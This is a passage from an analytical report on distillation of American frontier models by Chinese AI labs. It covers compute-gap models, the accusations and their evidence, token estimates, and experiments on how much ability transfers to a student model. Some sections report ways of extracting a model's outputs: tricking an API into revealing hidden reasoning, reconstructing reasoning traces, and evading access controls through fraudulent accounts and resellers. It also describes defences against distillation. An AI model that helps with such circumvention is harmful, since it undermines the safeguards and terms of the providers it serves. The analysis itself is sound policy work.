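Nobody who holds this view has measured how far a cutoff would set Chinese labs back. Millidge says it would not hamper them "massively", and Xu calls the setback temporary. Lambert comes closest to giving a number, saying in the podcast that a lab can gain "a few months on a specific domain" by using a frontier model's outputs to get started.

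If that is right, and the delay is about the same in each new domain, a lab six months behind might fall to nine months behind but then advance as fast as before. Anthropic's forecast, which also assumes that the labs lose restricted chips, implies a lasting slowdown. Lambert's estimate would move closer to Anthropic's if making the replacement data used compute that a lab needed for its next model.

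Distillation could account for little of a Chinese model's total ability and still explain much of its advantage over American open models. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, in an article that Thompson quotes, argue that distillation closes the expensive last part of the gap between a strong base model and a near-frontier one.

Open-weight teachers are a better replacement for some followers than for others. A small lab that loses access to Claude can distill Kimi K3 instead. Moonshot, which made K3, has few other open-weight models as good to learn from, so it would have to produce more of its own data or buy it from experts.

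Lambert and Millidge both have an interest in the answer. Lambert opposes a broad crackdown and worked on post-training for the Olmo models at Ai2, a research institute that distilled both open and closed models. Millidge's company also distils. Their experience helps them understand the process better than most commentators do, but neither has shown what happens when a leading lab stops distilling.

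*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, although Anthropic detected far fewer exchanges from it than from Moonshot or MiniMax. This counts against a simple link between how much a lab distils and how good its models are. But Anthropic sees only the use it detects of its own models, and the three labs differ in many other ways. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how much distillation contributes, including whether existing open-weight models could provide the same benefit.

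## The view that computing power sets the pace

Epoch AI takes a position between these two views. In its April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, it argues that distillation lets followers reach a given level of capability with less compute, but that how close they stay to the frontier still depends mostly on how much compute they have.

### Three ways to make up for missing compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A lab with a tenth of the compute can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers, so it has to get more out of each chip. It can do this by inventing better methods faster than the leaders do, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models.

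Epoch AI asks of each route whether it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. What matters is the gap in effective compute:

$$\text{effective gap} = \frac{C_L \times e_L}{C_F \times e_F}$$

Here *C* is a lab's compute, *e* is how efficiently the lab uses it, and the subscripts stand for leader and follower. If a new technique doubles efficiency at both labs, the gains cancel out and a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

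Epoch AI concludes that the leading labs probably innovate faster than followers. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI labs spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), bring bigger gains at larger scale and so favour the leaders. The leaders can also pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But followers also invent things, and DeepSeek introduced the form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against its group's average. A shortage of chips gives a lab good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a leader may be more cautious because a failed idea costs more when the training run is many times larger.

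Copying can be quick. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, built a rival within seven months. Their version scored about 80 per cent on a standard test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could learn what works by copying. Leaders copy too, especially from open-weight models and published papers. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks.

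Only the use of rivals' models clearly passes the test, since a leader can learn much less from a weaker model than a follower can from a stronger one. Frontier labs offset some of this advantage by distilling their own models.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation could bring a follower close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls this a weak guess. The estimate draws on a few cases, including Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and OpenAI's "mini" models, and the apparent saving varies enormously depending on the test. Some cases show savings in training data and others in model size, and neither can be converted precisely into a saving in compute.

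If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute three times as productive, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold (10 ÷ 3). Without distillation, the gap returns to tenfold, and the follower would have to triple its compute or find another threefold gain in efficiency to make up the loss.

The essay gives four reasons for caution about the saving:

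- A much smaller student loses some of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of skills.
- Distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.
- Frontier labs could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers.
- A follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

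The estimate also may not apply to a lab's whole compute budget, because the evidence concerns training a model, while the tenfold gap is in total compute, much of which goes on experiments. If final training runs took a fifth of a follower's research compute, cutting them to a third of their size would reduce the total by only about 13 per cent. A full threefold saving would require the follower's experiments to use less compute as well. That could happen, because a lab with good worked examples has less to find out for itself, but the cases behind the estimate do not test this.

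### Why a steady lag might reflect a steady compute gap

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The April essay suggests that the lag has not changed much because the overall compute gap has not either. This too is a weak guess, since Epoch AI lacks good data on the labs' total compute. Its data on individual training runs show the compute gap growing somewhat.

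A simple model shows how a constant ratio produces a constant lag. Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor *g* each year at both labs, and the follower has an effective gap of *R*. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Part of *g* comes from more chips and part from better methods. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If better methods multiplied the effect of those chips by another 2.5 a year, *g* would be 10. The 2.5 is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

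| Gap in compute | Saving from distillation | Effective gap | Lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Threefold | 3.3 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | None | 10 times | 12 months |
| 6 times | Threefold | 2 times | 4 months |
| 12 times | None | 12 times | 13 months |

In the first two rows, losing distillation sets the follower back by about six months, and this happens only once if its share of compute holds steady. That is closer to Lambert's figure of a few months in each field than to the lasting slowdown that Anthropic forecasts.

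Researchers at DeepSeek have made an estimate of similar size. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Information that in October the researchers expected the lag to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation.

But the steady lag is not strong evidence for Epoch AI's explanation, because Chinese labs could also query American models throughout those years. Distinguishing the two explanations requires one input, either computing power or access to American models, to change while the other stays the same.

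### The compute gap in late 2026

Recent estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about sixfold to 25-fold, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 per cent of AI chips since 2022 have ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December, compares American capacity with all the capacity available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looks at compute for training AI in a report that ServerNews (2026) summarised in October.

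Other comparisons are narrower. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres and compares it with that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI has also compared the computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia will produce this year.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
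|---|---|---|
| US capacity and all compute available to Chinese firms | About 6 times | Rhodium Group |
| AI chips located in each country | About 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger data centre | About 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute for training AI | About 16 times | Institute for Progress |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 times | Epoch AI |

The training figure is the most relevant to how fast labs can improve their models. The last row overstates the gap between the countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese labs use its chips too, many of them smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

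How much distillation could explain depends heavily on the estimate of the compute gap. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress puts Chinese models about 6.5 months behind despite a sixteenfold gap, and names distillation as a key reason. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixteenfold gap should produce a lag of about 14 months. A 6.5-month lag corresponds to an effective gap of only 3.5-fold, so something must be making Chinese compute about 4.6 times as productive, which fits Epoch AI's "several-fold". But if the true gap is sixfold, as Rhodium Group estimates, this unexplained factor shrinks to 1.7. The factor covers everything that makes Chinese labs look more efficient, including their own inventions and any special preparation for benchmarks.

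The gap may be about to widen. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027. That is slower than OpenAI's recent growth, and the forecast relied on the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s rented from foreign clouds. In November the US government began requiring licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital in training Kimi K3.

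Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rental, combined with an end to licensed chip sales, would double the overall compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. If Chinese labs also lost a threefold saving from distillation, their effective gap would grow from twofold to twelvefold. In the simple model above, their lag would then grow from about four months to 13, just within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic forecasts for 2028 if Washington closes both routes. Losing distillation would add nearly six of those roughly nine extra months, and the chip restrictions nearly four. The lag would grow steadily while the compute gap widened, then stop growing once the gap stabilized.

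### Could efficiency or Chinese chips close the gap?

Several analysts think Chinese labs are making up for scarce compute mainly by using it more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports their view that distillation is not the only explanation for the narrowing gap, although US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it. The analyst Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee in April that China's AI industry concentrates more on efficient models and on putting AI to use, partly because compute and capital are scarce.

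Moonshot says Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, which is the sort of gain these analysts have in mind. A gain of that size would reduce a tenfold gap to fourfold if no leading lab could match it. But American labs were improving their own methods over the same period, and they can study K3 because its weights are public. Efficiency gains narrow the gap only to the extent that Chinese labs make them faster than American labs do or keep them private, which is hard to do when they publish their models.

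The case for Chinese chips looks strong if one considers only the Chinese market. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of high-end AI chip sales in China this year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can handle a very large training run.

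Chinese-made AI chips are still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, so these figures understate the national supply. Chinese production could matter much more later. Rhodium Group projects that, under strict American controls, the gap in computing power between the United States and China in 2030 would be 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows fast.

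China could also concentrate its compute in fewer labs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can get enough chips to match American labs. A third of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress credits to China would be about 1.5 million, a little less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, and China's total includes chips that are serving customers and chips in foreign data centres that Beijing does not control.

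The April essay also describes how the capability gap could grow while the compute ratio stays fixed. Frontier labs can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A follower with a constant share of the world's chips would then fall further behind, even with access to the leaders' outputs.

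## What is established about labs training on rivals' outputs

Most of the public record on distillation consists of accusations by American AI companies and the US government. The rest is a handful of admissions and some research papers that report using it. The accusations include details on who queried American models and how often, but much less on what the labs then did with the answers.

### The dispute over DeepSeek R1

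In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese copying. The evidence came from account activity in 2024, when, Just Security reports, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Neither the companies nor Sacks published the underlying records.

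According to Interconnects, OpenAI also made the more specific charge that DeepSeek had tricked the API into revealing hidden reasoning traces. This would matter more than ordinary use of ChatGPT, because R1 was remarkable for its reasoning.

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper along with the referees' comments and the company's replies. In its replies, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from those answers indirectly. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be certain that DeepSeek was right. But he thought other labs' results with the published method suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

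Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. But external data need not come from a rival's model, so that description doesn't contradict what DeepSeek told the referees. Outsiders can't check either account, because DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data.

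### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's first counts

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo as reporting activity by accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees". According to FDD, OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through intermediaries, including unauthorised resellers. The Taipei Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences and believed DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor.

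An account linked to an employee is good evidence that someone at DeepSeek was using ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence of distillation, because engineers also use ChatGPT to write code and look things up.

Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February handled this problem better because it described the requests as well as the accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it identified each lab with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

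Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Some of their prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step, which has few obvious uses other than making training data. Others asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and later in the campaign Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

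MiniMax's total is the largest of the three and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic says MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, but a lab collecting examples of Claude writing software sends much the same requests as a lab that simply uses Claude to write software. Anthropic says distillation traffic differs because it is highly repetitive and concentrates on a few abilities, with near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. That is a reasonable test, but Anthropic has not published the data others would need to apply it. It also says one reseller network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but does not explain how it separated them when counting.

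### The White House memo and the letter on Alibaba

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology, wrote in a White House memo that foreign entities, based mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models (WYSU, 2026). Kratsios also predicted that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

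China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "baseless". In the same week, the State Department sent a cable about distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. GMA Network reported that none of the three immediately responded to questions about it.

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

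If the figures are right, this campaign produced far more exchanges in 45 days than Anthropic had attributed to the other three labs combined. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy legitimate customer could easily send 26 a day, so the accusation depends on whether Anthropic correctly linked thousands of accounts to one another and then to Alibaba.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collected all four counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It puts the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges, and warns that the counts are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. The counts are also minimums and cover different periods, so they do not reliably rank the labs by how much they distil.

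### How much text this could have produced

An exchange can be one sentence or a long program, so the counts need converting into tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February disclosure. The same assumption gives 290 to 720 billion for Alibaba. The table also includes a much lower rate of 1,000 tokens per exchange.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 | Tokens at 25,000 |
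|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has 20 billion tokens. At Lambert's rates, the February total is about 8 to 20 times the size of the Olmo set and 40 to 100 times the size of the R1 set. The Alibaba total is 14 to 36 times the size of the Olmo set and 70 to 180 times the size of the R1 set.

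Lambert's range may be too high for much of this traffic. It suits long answers that include full reasoning, but Claude does not show customers its raw reasoning. An agent writing software also works in many small steps, each of which may count as an exchange. If a task takes 50 steps and Claude writes 1,000 tokens in each, the lab gets 50,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the same task would count as 1.25 million tokens.

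Even at the low rate, Alibaba would have collected more text than the whole Olmo set, and MiniMax about two-thirds as much. Both would have had enough for a serious SFT dataset if most of the text was good enough to keep. It is less certain that Moonshot would have had enough, because its total falls from well above the Olmo set to slightly below the R1 set at the low rate.

DeepSeek's total is small, and Lambert is probably right that it would have had a negligible effect on the company's next flagship model. But at 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be close to the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, so it could have been useful for a smaller project. The real total is probably lower, because grading an answer takes much less text than writing one.

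The text would also have been cheap. Alibaba's total would cost about $9 million to $22 million, excluding input tokens, at $30 per million output tokens, the price Thompson gave for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's prices differ, and resellers may charge less.

All these figures leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect and any use of GPT, Gemini or Grok. According to Interconnects, the February counts are only a small part of the synthetic data that developers generate through American companies' APIs.

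### Kimi K3 and the September advisory

In July Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, wrote on X that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He did not say what the information was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

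Moonshot denied distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence". It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

The release dates allow a rough check on whether the accusation is plausible. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a lab could collect almost 24 million exchanges in that time. Moonshot could therefore have gathered many of Fable's answers in time to improve K3's post-training, but K3 already had most of its general ability by then.

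The government's fullest accusation came on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which also goes by Z.AI). They said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also linked American models to Chinese ones:

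| Lab | American models it allegedly distilled | Model it allegedly trained or improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Several versions of Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Several versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4 |
| Alibaba | Several versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | Qwen family |

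The agencies don't show how they established these links, and some of the details cannot be right. They say DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by the end of January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

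The list for Moonshot has problems too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the list contains 18 models, but one of Google's image models appears twice, under its official name and its nickname. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes are a reason to put less weight on claims that a particular American model helped train a particular Chinese one, but they don't undermine the general charge, for which the agencies may have secret evidence.

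The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these labs develop models. The volume shows that the labs found the answers useful, but it doesn't establish that they needed them.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Chen and Li complained in the state newspaper *Global Times* that the advisory gave no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Chinese officials may have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at the July talks in Chengdu they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

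### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence comes from the people who did the distilling. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the training material.

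The Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper that used OpenAI's o1 to train a Qwen model was one of these documents. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, describes two others. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training examples in foreign languages. They scored and improved these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

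The researchers explain who sent these requests and why, so nobody has to infer it from account records. The Alibaba paper is especially useful because Alibaba also makes some of China's leading models. But these projects trained small models for particular purposes, and their methods may not reflect how Alibaba trains its flagship model.

The papers also show that distillers do not always need the newest teacher model. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. An old model may be good enough for a narrow task such as planning, and it costs less to query.

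Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers to use. The documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

### Developers outside China

Labs outside China also train on rivals' outputs. The most prominent admission is still Elon Musk's, made during a court case against OpenAI in 2026. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, Musk at first said only that "generally all the AI companies" do this. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly". The admission is more credible than most of the accusations because Musk made it under oath and against his own interest. But it doesn't show which Grok models were involved or how much they gained.

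xAI has also complained of distillation by others. Mahmood's testimony lists it with Google and Anthropic among the American companies that have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

Smaller American developers have been open about training on rivals' outputs. Beren Millidge, for example, acknowledges that Zyphra does it in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Academics also do it. Stanford researchers generated the 2023 Alpaca dataset with an OpenAI model, and Interconnects notes that a prominent early reasoning project built on Gemini while Google still displayed the model's reasoning traces.

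American companies do distil Chinese models, as the Commerce Ministry says. Nvidia, for example, used them for Nemotron. The comparison with Chinese labs' distillation of American models is imperfect, though, because Chinese labs have published many of their models for others to use. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs and does not sell access in China.

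American and Chinese developers can both use distillation, so its use alone cannot explain why some Chinese labs have done better than American makers of open models. It could explain the difference only if the Chinese labs distilled more, distilled from better models or made better use of the results.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude or ChatGPT. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, for example, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT. These answers don't prove that a developer trained its model on a rival's outputs, because a language model has no memory of how it was trained. It gives whichever name its training and the current conversation make most likely.

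Lambert thinks that when another lab's model calls itself Claude, the cause is supervised fine-tuning on Claude's answers. A model trained to predict the next token learns phrases that recur in its data, and Claude's answers sometimes include its name. If a lab trains on millions of these answers without removing the name, its model may learn to introduce itself as Claude.

A model can also come to identify itself as ChatGPT or Claude in other ways. By 2024 the web contained many conversations with ChatGPT, so a model could learn the name in pretraining without its developer querying OpenAI. This is the indirect route that DeepSeek acknowledged to the *Nature* referees. A lab may also have distilled an open-weight model that had learned from Claude. And some users run Chinese models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose built-in instructions identify the model as Claude.

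If a model repeatedly calls itself Claude in plain conversation, in several languages, that is better evidence of training on a rival's outputs than a single screenshot. It is probably also better evidence than a model calling itself ChatGPT, a name far more common online. Even then, it only suggests that the training data included some of Claude's text. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model the name but far too few to teach it to program.

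The absence of such slips does not show that a lab avoided training on a rival's outputs, because deleting a name from a dataset is easy. The September advisory alleges that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies do not explain why, but answers collected this way might already contain MiniMax's name.

### Which answers reached which models

Anthropic's account of MiniMax comes closest to connecting a rival's answers with a finished model. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says it could follow the process from data collection to launch. Together with the match to MiniMax's product plans, this makes it likely that some of Claude's answers went into that model. But Anthropic does not name the model, and could not have seen how many of the answers MiniMax discarded.

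A lab may discard most of what it collects, because it has to remove wrong answers, near-duplicates and anything that makes the student model worse in testing. Providers are also trying to make the answers less useful. The September advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to reduce the value of Claude's outputs for distillation. The agencies say that distillers check the quality of what they receive. The same number of exchanges could therefore produce much less useful data in late 2026 than a year earlier.

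SCSP, which favours a tougher response to distillation, cautions that the narrowing performance gap between Chinese and American models does not show what caused it, since Chinese labs have also made real engineering advances. The accused labs could show what they trained on by publishing their data, as the Olmo team does. Measuring how much rivals' outputs helped would also require training the same model again without them.

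## How much ability passes from teacher to student

Researchers outside the leading labs have trained the same student model on different teachers' outputs, or on none, and tested the results. No such comparison is public for the leading labs themselves. The students are much smaller than the models in dispute, but the experiments still show a good deal about which abilities transfer easily and what hinders transfer.

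### What DeepSeek-R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek trained the small models it released alongside R1 in January 2025 on R1's outputs, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Four of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists their scores on three tests. AIME is a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

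| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more total parameters than the largest student, but the student needs nearly as much computing power per token.

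From the largest student to the smallest, scores fall by 10 points on MATH, 28 on GPQA and 44 on AIME. The smallest student, with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, gets 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent of R1's score on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scores only 9 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves also depend on the benchmark. Epoch AI found that distillation seemed to cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but the compute needed for a given GPQA score only severalfold. One likely reason is that MATH has become too easy. Every model in the table scores above 80 per cent on it, so a student can look almost as good as R1 without being able to solve hard problems.

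Another reason is that reasoning seems to transfer more easily than facts. A worked solution demonstrates a method that applies to many problems, whereas a fact about one enzyme helps with very few questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model, describes a small test of this. The team trained a partly trained model on 5 billion more tokens, once with web text alone and once with reasoning examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini added. With the reasoning examples, the model scored 27 per cent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 18 per cent without them, and 20 per cent on a coding test, compared with 8 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 54 per cent with the examples and 55 per cent without them.

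*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for students trained to match the teacher's full probabilities. A follower that distils a frontier model can therefore expect to gain more in mathematics and coding than in breadth of knowledge, which must come mainly from its own pretraining.

### Answers, summaries and full reasoning

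*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a student can learn when the provider hides its model's raw reasoning. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or 5,000 from MATH. The teachers were small or mid-sized commercial models that supplied summaries of their reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained students on bare answers and on the full reasoning of an open model, the 7B student of R1 from the table above.

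| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Full reasoning from the 7B open model | About 57% | 15.2% |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but 5,000 examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch. The student could probably do much of the arithmetic already, and learned to write out its steps and give the answer in the expected form, which it could not have learned from bare answers.

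On MATH, the summaries raised the student's score by only 1 to 5 points over training on bare answers. The 7B open model was also about as good a teacher as the three commercial ones. This suggests that the student was the bottleneck, because it could not use what the better teachers offered.

Training on summaries worked nearly as well as training on full reasoning on both tests. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries and the full reasoning came from different teachers, and a stronger student might gain more from the full reasoning. Still, the result qualifies Lambert's view that such data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. Zhang (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, also found that a student can acquire much of a model's reasoning ability even when the model's traces are hidden.

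A provider can also alter the text that customers see, as the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends for suspected distillers. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher away from the words that would most improve a student. The researchers' own method, which is cheaper, blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

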